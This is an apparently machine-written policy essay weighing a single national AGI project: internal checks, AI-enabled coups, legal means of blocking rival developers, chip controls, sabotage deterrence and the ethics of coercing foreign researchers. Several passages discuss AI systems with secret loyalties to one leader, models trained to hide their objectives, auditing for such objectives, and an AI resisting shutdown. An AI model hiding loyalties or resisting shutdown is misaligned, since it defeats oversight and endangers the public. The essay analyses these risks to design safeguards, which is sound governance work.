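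Most of these concerns matter less if AI improves slowly. A single project might then resemble AT&T, which had great power over telephone calls but little over anything else. The US government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984, and it could do the same to an AI monopoly if it acted before the project gained a decisive strategic advantage.

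## Can checks inside a project hold once it has no rivals?

A government could break up an AI monopoly only while it was still stronger than the monopoly, and only if it wanted to. If the monopoly belonged to the government, the people able to break it up might be the ones who benefited from it. A single project would therefore need safeguards of its own, such as auditors, an independent board and rules about what its AI may do. These would have to keep working even as the project became more powerful than the people enforcing them.

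### How a merger concentrates power

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways merging the American developers would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors. It would gain its former rivals' chips and researchers, and nobody outside would be well placed to expose its wrongdoing. An engineer at a rival company knows how a developer might rig a model, and the rival could win customers by revealing that a model was rigged. Competition also gives each company a reason to prove that its AI serves customers rather than the company.

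A merger would also leave everyone else with weaker AI. A company with rivals has to sell its good models quickly or lose customers, but a monopoly could keep its best model to itself for a year without losing any. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties would then be scrutinising the monopoly with AI a year older than its own.

Finally, the project would be closer to the president. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with AI developers however many there are, but the president can't follow five companies closely at once. A single project would get more of the president's time and of the government's other resources, and the government would become less independent of the organisation it was supposed to supervise.

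These are arguments about incentives, and Hadshar and Davidson don't measure the effects. Their size depends partly on what would happen without a merger. If one company was going to pull far ahead anyway, merging the others into it would have a smaller effect.

### From concentration to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse an order or report it to a journalist.

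If AI replaced most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, a leader who controlled the AI would need very few willing people. Nobody would have to design the AI for a coup. Because the president is the commander-in-chief, it would seem natural for military AI to obey both the president and the law. Designers in a hurry might never decide which the AI should obey when the two conflict.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while really serving one person. Forethought thinks the people most likely to create one are leaders of AI projects, particularly once AI does most of the development work and few employees are left to notice. A compromised model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build, and eventually to systems the army buys. With several developers of similar ability, the government could use one developer's AI to monitor another's.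 With a single project, only the project would understand its models well enough to check them, and the AI doing the checking might have the same loyalty.

The third danger is that a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. A project would have good reasons to restrict AI that could hack computers or design weapons, but its leaders might demand an exemption. A president with exclusive access to AI that gives outstanding political and legal advice might not need soldiers to seize power. He could use the advice to win elections by large margins, enforce the law selectively against opponents, and find loopholes in the constitution.

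In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the head of a government project gradually replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He worries that the Pentagon will turn superintelligence into a weapon, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, he takes over the country. Vetting the staff for ambition might not have caught him, because at first he seems to have acted out of fear of what others would do.

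Much of this is conjecture about AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report. The possibility of hidden loyalties has some experimental support, since researchers had already trained models to conceal their aims. At the time, Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

### A design that mostly targets accidents

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government-run project. She based them partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and partly on how other dangerous industries and government agencies work.

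Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities quickly, and could dissent anonymously through a representative. Any technical employee could halt a training run, as any worker can halt a Toyota production line, but a longer pause would need more senior approval. Auditors would examine the project's safety practices, while a separate team estimated the chance of a catastrophe. Other groups would plan for international crises and develop ways to verify treaties. The project would also limit how far AI could speed up its research, so that people could keep up with what it was doing.

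The most powerful check would be a board of civilian experts whose legal authority came from Congress. The technical teams would have to present evidence of safety to the board before training a model, after pre-training, before using it internally, and before giving it wider permissions. Each time, they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

These features are mainly meant to prevent accidents and misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope, although she wants the project to plan for an internal coup. Responding to one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. She would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, to keep it from becoming too powerful. But an AI that reliably obeyed one person might be technically safe, and a board with such a narrow job might have to approve it. She does mention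 that the board could set a limit on the risk of concentrated power, which would help if the board enforced it.

Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents are better evidence that these procedures can run smoothly than that they would restrain a leader. In its first year, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one, but a president can still ignore a prompt warning. She also notes that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from dissenting through official channels.

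### Rules and audits

Forethought proposes checks that target coups more directly. It wants developers to publish at least a redacted version of the rules they train their AI to follow. The rules would require the AI to obey the law, refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system and, when working for the government, refuse to serve a political party's interests. These rules would make it harder to use AI openly in a coup, and publishing them would let outsiders object if a rule put the president above the law.

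The rules would help least in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. Whoever directs the training could also change the rules. Forethought points out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, but if the government ran the project, it would be both the supplier and the customer.

An independent audit might catch a loyalty that the published rules didn't reveal. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams that could see its training data found the objective, while a team that could only use the model did not. This is evidence that auditors need deep access, but it doesn't show that they would succeed against a project that used much better AI than theirs to hide something.

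The project could also cite secrecy to refuse them access. Auditors inside the government could also be fired. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing a special inspector general for the project, but President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in the first week of his second term.

### Congress, the courts and the board

Congress and the courts could stop a president from using the project against political opponents if they found out in time. Forethought therefore wants legislators from all the major parties to know what the project's AI can do, what rules it follows and how the project uses its computing power. This check could disappear if Congress lost interest, or weaken if a president withheld information.

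The Supreme Court has made it easier for the president to fire the members of a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. She modelled its appointments on bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members oversee nuclear power. Since 1935, the Court had allowed Congress to protect members of some such commissions from being fired without good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices overruled that precedent and held that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

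According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The case did not concern AI, but the president could probably also remove members of a board that controlled a government AI project without cause.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. The Court ruled 5–4 that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could keep her job while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The justices relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service, and a new AI board would have no such tradition.

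Congress could still make a board harder to get around. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could require Senate confirmation of members, a minimum number of members present, and a supermajority for decisions. How well this worked would depend on what happened when the board couldn't act.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design requires a board to approve training runs, which is a safer default than letting them go ahead unless the board objects. Suppose the board has seven members and needs five votes to act. If the president fired three of them, the other four couldn't approve a run until the Senate confirmed a replacement, whereas under the other rule they couldn't stop one. The design would still fail if the Senate confirmed anyone the president chose, or if the president ignored the board and nobody enforced the law.

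### Sharing control and access

Dividing authority would make it harder for one insider to misuse the AI. The project could give different teams control of different stages of training, require several people to approve sensitive uses, and prevent any individual from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup.

For example, suppose five officials each independently have a 20 percent chance of agreeing to an unlawful order. If any one of them could authorise it alone, a president who picked one at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. But if the president had chosen all five for their loyalty, requiring three to agree would add little protection, so whoever appoints the officials can defeat this check without repealing it.

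Wide access would keep the project's leaders from having much better advice than everyone else. Forethought would prefer to make AI that is good at strategy available to the public. If that were too dangerous, the project could still share it with its employees, auditors, every political party and foreign governments. Forethought would restrict access to hacking and military capabilities more tightly, but never to a single actor.

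Letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, as in Hadshar and Davidson's design, would also widen access. But the project could delay its new models or stop sharing them, and customers would have no other supplier. They would probably complain loudly, and politicians might find it hard to ignore businesses that depended on the service.

Hadshar and Davidson also mention restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits would make it harder for the project to turn a lead in AI into wealth and political support. If the project couldn't earn money, it might have to ask Congress for its budget, which would give Congress another way to control it. The limits would do less to restrain a president, who can campaign for the project without spending its money. Congress could repeal them, and a project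 that was short of funds would have a reasonable argument for repeal. Hadshar and Davidson offer the limits only as examples and give no evidence of how well they would work.

### Rules are easier to remove than rivals

All these checks are policies, and the people they bind could change or ignore many of them. Competition is harder to get rid of. A company with rivals has a reason to share its models whatever the rules say, because it would otherwise lose customers, while a single project would share them only because a rule required it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they haven't seen a plan that comes close to being robust enough.

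This contrast is a little too sharp, because a government strong enough to abolish the checks might also be able to take over the project's rivals. The project may have begun that way. But a takeover is slow and public, and the companies can fight it in court, while an official might be able to revoke an auditor's access in an afternoon.

Competition can also weaken some safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that another American company would keep going. So rivals are probably better than rules at exposing wrongdoing and keeping AI widely available, but they may make it harder to keep expensive precautions.

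### Binding a project early

Checks may be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will run the project. A senator who fears the other party might control it has good reason to support limits that apply to both parties. Forethought hopes for a broad consensus of this kind, in which powerful people keep each other in check.

Congress also has a legal reason to act early, since it would be easier to withhold a dangerous power when creating the project than to remove it later. The Congressional Research Service reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto an attempt to take power back from the agencies. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto.

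Early checks might deter people who could get around them. Forethought thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance to seize power. If a leader first had to fire the auditors, replace several officials and retrain the AI, other people would have more warning and more time to resist. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it on an AI project, and it offers less protection against a determined plotter.

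Checks would probably last longer if important decisions needed approval from people the project couldn't fire, such as judges, opposition politicians or representatives of allied governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that countries sharing a project would probably demand checks, because each would fear losing power to the others.

But outsiders need control over something the project can't replace. If allied governments had to approve every military use of a model, the project might secretly train another model and use that. The governments would be safer if they also controlled the computing power needed for training.

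Hastings-Woodhouse describes research on chips that would work only with a valid licence. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, concluded that such chips were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy. The main proposals would use them to enforce export controls and treaties, but outsiders might also be able to use them to hold a project to its charter.

A simpler measure is to take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and store it in several safe places. If someone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. This would expose secret changes to an approved model, but not a hidden loyalty planted during training.

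Forethought also wants employees to keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them. This would preserve some of the need for human cooperation that makes coups difficult today. It would also slow the work, which a project without rivals could tolerate more easily than a company in a race. But if the project were racing China, its leaders would have an excuse to dismiss the employees.

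Outsiders can restrain a project only while it needs something from them, such as chips, money or labour. If it could make its own chips, fund itself and run entirely on AI workers, it could ignore them. The last safeguard inside the project would then be AI that refused unlawful orders, which would help only if the developers had trained the AI well and the project's leaders couldn't retrain it.

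## What would it take to stop other projects?

A project remains the only one only while somebody prevents everyone else from training comparable systems. Inside the United States, the government could hold rivals back with existing laws, but it would probably need a new one to ban their training outright. Abroad, it would need other governments to cooperate, or the means to force them. Stopping rivals would also get harder every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

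### Permission to train

The mildest measure is to require a licence. As of December 2026, no federal law requires American developers to ask permission before training a model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. Section 3(c) rules out using the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing.

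Ten days later the Commerce Department blocked two models anyway. Its letter to Anthropic required an export licence before any foreigner, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

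OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group, and waited for approval before launching it widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. It warns that a president could secretly approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's. If a president did this often enough, the favoured developer could have the market to itself, though its rivals could still train models.

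The order against Anthropic rested on uncertain law. Under the export rules, a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology, whereas a customer who types a question gets only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers the government's reading a stretch. The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay points out that the rules don't treat sharing the machine-readable version of a program as this kind of export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

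Even on the government's reading, export law covers only transfers, so it would not stop a company from training a model with American staff and keeping it in the country. Losing foreign staff and customers would hurt the company badly, but it could carry on.

Several bills would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the most comprehensive would let a new regulator block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Requiring approval only for release would still let a company train a model and use it internally.

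The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a similar gap. It would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as an AI resisting shutdown, and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. But under its initial definitions it covers only companies that offer their AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a rich newcomer training in private with no customers.

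The Ban Superintelligence Act comes closest to what an exclusive project would need. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Developers would need permits to work on "advanced" AI, and a new federal department would decide what counts as advanced and have full access to their data centres. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Sanders wants to stop superintelligence, but a department with these powers could create a monopoly by issuing only one permit.

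### Compulsory orders and seizure

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of their other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that the president might also use the Act to claim the computing capacity that rivals would need.

The text of the Act makes this harder than it sounds. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to the market. Advanced chips might well qualify. But suppose American data centres held a million suitable chips and the government's project could use 400,000. The president could plausibly claim those, but it would be much harder to claim the other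 600,000 just to keep them idle, and they would be enough for a rival project.

The Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the last extension ran to 30 September 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the Act lapsed for a time in late 2025. A project that relied on the Act for its monopoly could lose that monopoly if Congress missed a renewal deadline.

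The government would need a new law to seize the companies. The original Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. In the Youngstown case in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Sanders's office valued half of the large AI companies at $7 trillion, although that figure includes data-centre and robotics firms. Taking only the model weights would be cheaper but would probably still require compensation, since the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property.

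A ban on training might cost the government far less than a purchase. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when Kansas prohibited alcohol. Courts have since required payment for regulations that go too far, so AI companies would sue. But the government would have a stronger defence if it banned dangerous work for everyone than if it took the companies' models and continued the work itself, which is close to what an exclusive project would do.

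### Secrets and the people who know them

Rivals who learned how the project trained its models could save years of work without stealing any weights. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act addresses a similar problem with nuclear weapons by making information about their design secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

Congress would need to pass a new law to stop private AI researchers from publishing, and that law would face a challenge under the First Amendment. The president can already classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would cover a national project and its contractors but not what a private company discovers by itself. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials suppress a patent application, but a developer can avoid this by not filing one. Export rules mostly exempt published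 research.

The government can't force researchers to stay in their jobs, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. It could bind a project's staff to secrecy for life and prosecute those who revealed classified work. Stopping them from joining an American competitor would be harder. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, won't enforce ordinary noncompete contracts, so Congress would have to override state law. If competing projects were already illegal, though, staff would have no legal competitor in the country to join.

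The bigger concern would be researchers who went abroad. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and it might try a similar rule for training AI. That rule would not cover foreign researchers who had learned the same methods and gone home.

### Chips and inspections abroad

Although American law gives the government no direct authority over a Chinese or French company training a model in its own country, it does give the government influence over the company's supplies. Taiwan's chipmakers depend partly on American technology, as does the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The United States claims the right to control many foreign products made with such technology.

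This power has a firmer legal basis than the order against Anthropic, because selling a chip to China is plainly an export. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly used the same kind of private letter to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). But export controls can't recover chips a country already has or stop it from developing its own. They also depend on the Netherlands, Taiwan and other allies continuing to give up sales for the sake of a project that may exclude them.

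A more thorough scheme would count the chips and inspect how their owners use them. The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

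The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations.

To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one, so anyone trying to reach the upper limit much sooner would have to hide many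 more chips.

Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because nobody yet has a reliable way to verify their use remotely. The draft would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. These checks would become less useful if AI could do the research itself.

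Inspections can expose a secret project, but they can't stop a government that openly refuses to comply. Under the draft agreement, members would respond first with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the offending project by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

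The same enforcement system could protect a single project if the agreement exempted one facility, but the exemption would make enforcement harder. The exempt project would continue research into more efficient training, which a complete ban would stop, and each leaked discovery would help rivals train with fewer chips. Unless the other members had a real share in the project, they would also have to let inspectors into their data centres to protect somebody else's monopoly.

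### Sabotage and armed force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might stop each other without an agreement. If one country appeared close to using AI to dominate the world, its rivals could sabotage the attempt. They might start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist and that careful management could keep stable.

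*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides down. But it argues that deterrence would probably only delay AI and might lead to war. If developers learned to protect their systems from hackers and saboteurs, the only credible threat left would be a missile attack, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

The Stuxnet attack suggests that sabotage delays a project rather than stopping it. Around 2009 the computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI project might recover faster, because copies of its weights stored elsewhere would survive the destruction of a data centre.

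Deterrence of this kind also works against a single national project. If a country merged its developers, cut off everyone else's chips and raced towards superintelligence, its rivals would want to sabotage the project. To keep its project the only one, the country would have to be able to disable theirs while protecting its own. If both sides were vulnerable, they might restrain each other, but neither would have a monopoly.

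An agreement between the United States and China would make the threat of force against smaller countries more credible. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where both countries have a veto. If one of them broke the agreement, the other could hardly expect the Council to act, and would return to threatening sabotage. The Baruch Plan of 1946 tried to remove the veto for violations involving atomic energy.

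### Why the work gets harder

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today, and that better methods halve that number every year. After five years, training it would take about 3 x 10^25 operations. A law that banned training runs above 10^26 operations would cover the model at first, but not after a little more than three years.

The real decline seems to be faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who put the halving time at about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data end in 2023, so the current rate could be different. The table shows the requirement after five years at each rate, and how many H100 chips a developer would need to finish in 100 days.

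| Rate of decline | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| No decline | 10^27 | 290,000 |
| Halves every 14 months | 5 x 10^25 | 15,000 |
| Halves every year | 3 x 10^25 | 9,000 |
| Falls to a third every year | 4 x 10^24 | 1,200 |
| Halves every 5 months | 2 x 10^23 | 70 |

A government could hardly overlook 290,000 chips, which would use as much electricity as a city, but it might overlook 1,200, and newer chips would reduce the number further. At the rate Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to train the model would fall below a limit of 10^26 after about two years and below their own limit of 10^24 after about six, so they want to restrict research as well as chips. Otherwise, they warn, ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous, and nobody should want governments to monitor those.

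Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. But some improvements may help only very large models, so a small developer might gain less than the average suggests.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring more harmless work under their control. In the fourth row, they would have to monitor any organisation with about a thousand chips, including many ordinary companies and universities.

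A single project could keep improving its own models so that any model others trained in secret would be far weaker. This would keep the project ahead, but it wouldn't protect against dangers that come from a fixed ability, such as designing a biological weapon, because others would still reach that ability eventually. It would also put the project under constant pressure to hurry, when the main reason for giving it a monopoly was to let it slow down.

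### Models that anyone can already download

A ban that began in December 2026 would come too late to contain open-weight models that are only some months behind the best closed ones. People all over the world already have copies, and no new law could make everyone delete theirs.

The Trump administration's voluntary scheme doesn't try to stop other projects. It explicitly leaves open models alone once a developer has released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." The government could forbid American companies and agencies to use Chinese models, but criminals and foreigners would still have them.

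Owners of a copy can also improve it with little compute. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train, and adapting it to a dangerous task takes a thousandth as much, or 10^23. The adaptation would need approval under the institute's draft, but a law that covered only new runs above 10^26 would not apply to it. Some copies are also easy to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, fits on a single data-centre chip.

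Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act before anyone trains a system that is dangerous to run. Once such a system exists, limiting training wouldn't be enough, and governments would have to monitor how people used their chips for everyday work. It is debatable whether today's open models are already that dangerous, but they would still be available after a single project was set up.

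Rivals could download open models, but they would still need hundreds of thousands of chips to train a much better one. A government that controlled the chips could therefore keep others out of the next generation for a while. The project would start with a lead of a few months, which would grow only if the controls worked. Delaying the ban would make exclusivity harder to achieve, because each new open model released before it would give rivals a better starting point.

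## Can the coercion be justified to those it falls on?

To keep one project exclusive, somebody would have to force a researcher in Toronto to give up work she had trained for years to do, a company in Paris to close, and a country such as India to stop building its own frontier systems, even if none of them had done anything wrong.

An American researcher under an American ban could at least vote against it and challenge it in court, and an American company might win compensation. People abroad could do much less about an American decision, so the coercion is hardest to justify to them. Political philosophers disagree about how much justification people abroad could demand.

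### Who can demand a justification?

One answer comes from a debate about immigration. The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion* that border controls are democratically legitimate only if foreigners as well as citizens can take part in making them.

James argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* that people are autonomous only if they can form their own plans, have a decent range of options, and are independent of other people's wills. Coercion always takes away some independence, so whoever coerces people must justify it to them. For a democrat, this means that they must have had a real part in the decision, not just that they could reasonably have agreed to it. James also argues that a border law threatens every foreigner with force, including a Zambian who has never thought of moving to the United States,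 just as guards coerce even a prisoner who likes prison and never tries to escape.

The philosopher David Miller replied that a border merely prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them plenty of others. A supporter of an AI monopoly could likewise say that the Toronto researcher is free to work on anything else. Abizadeh answered that a law against murder also rules out only one thing but still needs democratic approval. James agrees with Abizadeh, but doubts that a border law coerces foreigners who never try to cross. James points out that prison guards have power over inmates and visitors but not over somebody cycling past.

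This objection doesn't help an AI monopoly much. The Zambian can avoid American border guards by staying at home, but a worldwide ban on training would apply to her there. James thinks a state needs democratic approval only from people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely, and a permanent ban would coerce foreigners in both ways.

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, takes a narrower view of what people owe to foreigners. A state forces its laws on its citizens and also treats them as joint authors of those laws, which is why they can demand equal treatment from each other. Foreigners have no such relationship with the state, so they can claim only respect for their basic rights and relief from extreme suffering. Beyond that, governments may bargain for their own advantage. On this view, the United States could keep most of the profits from AI without being unjust to India.

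Nagel's and Abizadeh's arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Nagel's is about fair shares and Abizadeh's is about who gets a say. Nagel's limit also holds only if there is no world sovereign. A project that could ban every country from training frontier AI, and enforce the ban, would come close to being one, except that most people under its rules would have had no part in writing them.

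Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, argues that two kinds of coercion need justification across borders. A person or state can coerce directly, for example by threatening to bomb a data centre. A system of rules can also coerce if enough people support it. If chipmakers, inspectors and customs officers in thirty countries each followed the rules, India might be unable to buy advanced chips from anybody, although none of them alone had forced it to give up AI. Under Valentini's distinction, the thirty countries could not disclaim responsibility for that result.

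### Developers don't ask permission either

A supporter of the ban can turn this argument against the developers. If a training run has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, its expected death toll is 80 million people, and hardly any of the people at risk will have agreed to it. The girl in the Azerbaijani village has the same claim to independence as the researcher in Toronto. A government that stops the run coerces a few thousand people to prevent them from risking 8 billion lives.

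Stopping the run also lets people choose later. They can still approve a dangerous system ten years after delaying it, but nobody can withdraw approval after an extinction. So a ban might protect people's ability to consent, even though the developers don't consent to the ban.

People impose small risks on each other all the time. Drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission, and this is acceptable because most pedestrians also benefit from cars, the danger to each of them is small, and their governments set speed limits. A race to build superintelligence meets none of these conditions, at least if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent.

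Developers have a better reply, which is that delay kills people too. Bostrom points out in a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that people are constantly dying of causes, such as ageing, that more advanced technology might prevent. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure. But that person can't accept the risk on behalf of the girl in Azerbaijan, who may be perfectly healthy.

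### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a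 decade.

A black ball could make destruction so easy that a few malicious people could bring it about, as would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It could also give governments and other powerful organisations strong incentives to do something reckless. Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a possible real example.

Closer policing of citizens wouldn't end a race between states, since the states themselves want to win it. Someone would have to be able to restrain the states. Bostrom thinks other countries could fairly complain about a country that refused to adopt vital safeguards against, say, an engineered plague, even if it refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy.

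Bostrom writes that, judged by the hypothesis alone, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. But he calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, deliberately says little about the dangers of global government, and gives no verdict on whether the world should have one. His argument also covers only the power to prevent devastation, so it wouldn't entitle a superpower to run the world's economy or decide who gets to use AI.

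The hypothesis also doesn't support a single project in particular, because an authority that banned superintelligence for everyone would end the race just as well. And a single project would offer little protection against another danger on Bostrom's list, in which all the key actors cooperate but wrongly agree that a technology is worth the risk.

### How likely, how near, and is there a milder way?

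Suppose that twenty developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that closed them all would, on average, close one that was going to cause a catastrophe and nineteen that weren't. Closing them all could easily be worth it. But the nineteen would bear a loss for everybody's safety, which is a good reason to compensate them even if the courts don't require it.

In a harsher example, Bostrom thinks the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after terrorists had destroyed a few cities with easily made nuclear bombs. Those people would have seen the destruction, whereas the case for closing AI companies rests on estimates that differ widely, even among experts. A government should therefore prefer measures it can undo if the estimates turn out to be too high, such as sealing a warehouse of chips, to bombing a data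 centre and killing its night staff.

Under the usual rule for self-defence, people may use force only against an imminent threat, partly because until then they can run away or call the police. Bostrom argues that for some technologies, waiting until the threat is imminent would be too late. States need years to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections, while disaster could follow within days of a danger becoming obvious. This is a good reason to prepare inspections and emergency powers early, but using it to justify attacking early is much more dangerous, because a government can say of almost any rival that waiting would be too risky. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

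A government should also use the mildest means that would work. In Gan's model, three laboratories under a common limit were as safe as a monopoly. If the same is true of real developers, the government cannot justify the closures to the two companies it closed, because a common limit would have been as safe and let them stay open.

### Why the enforcer can't just exempt itself

If a government forbids AI training because it endangers people who never agreed to the danger, then its own project should stop too. To exempt that project, the government has to find a difference between its own training and everyone else's that the others could accept as a reason.

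The project might compare itself to the police, who carry weapons that other people may not. Bostrom similarly suggests that a world authority could abolish national nuclear arsenals but keep some weapons itself, in case a country secretly rebuilt its own. The same reasoning would justify keeping whatever AI was needed to detect and stop illegal projects, but not building a more dangerous generation of AI unless enforcement depended on it.

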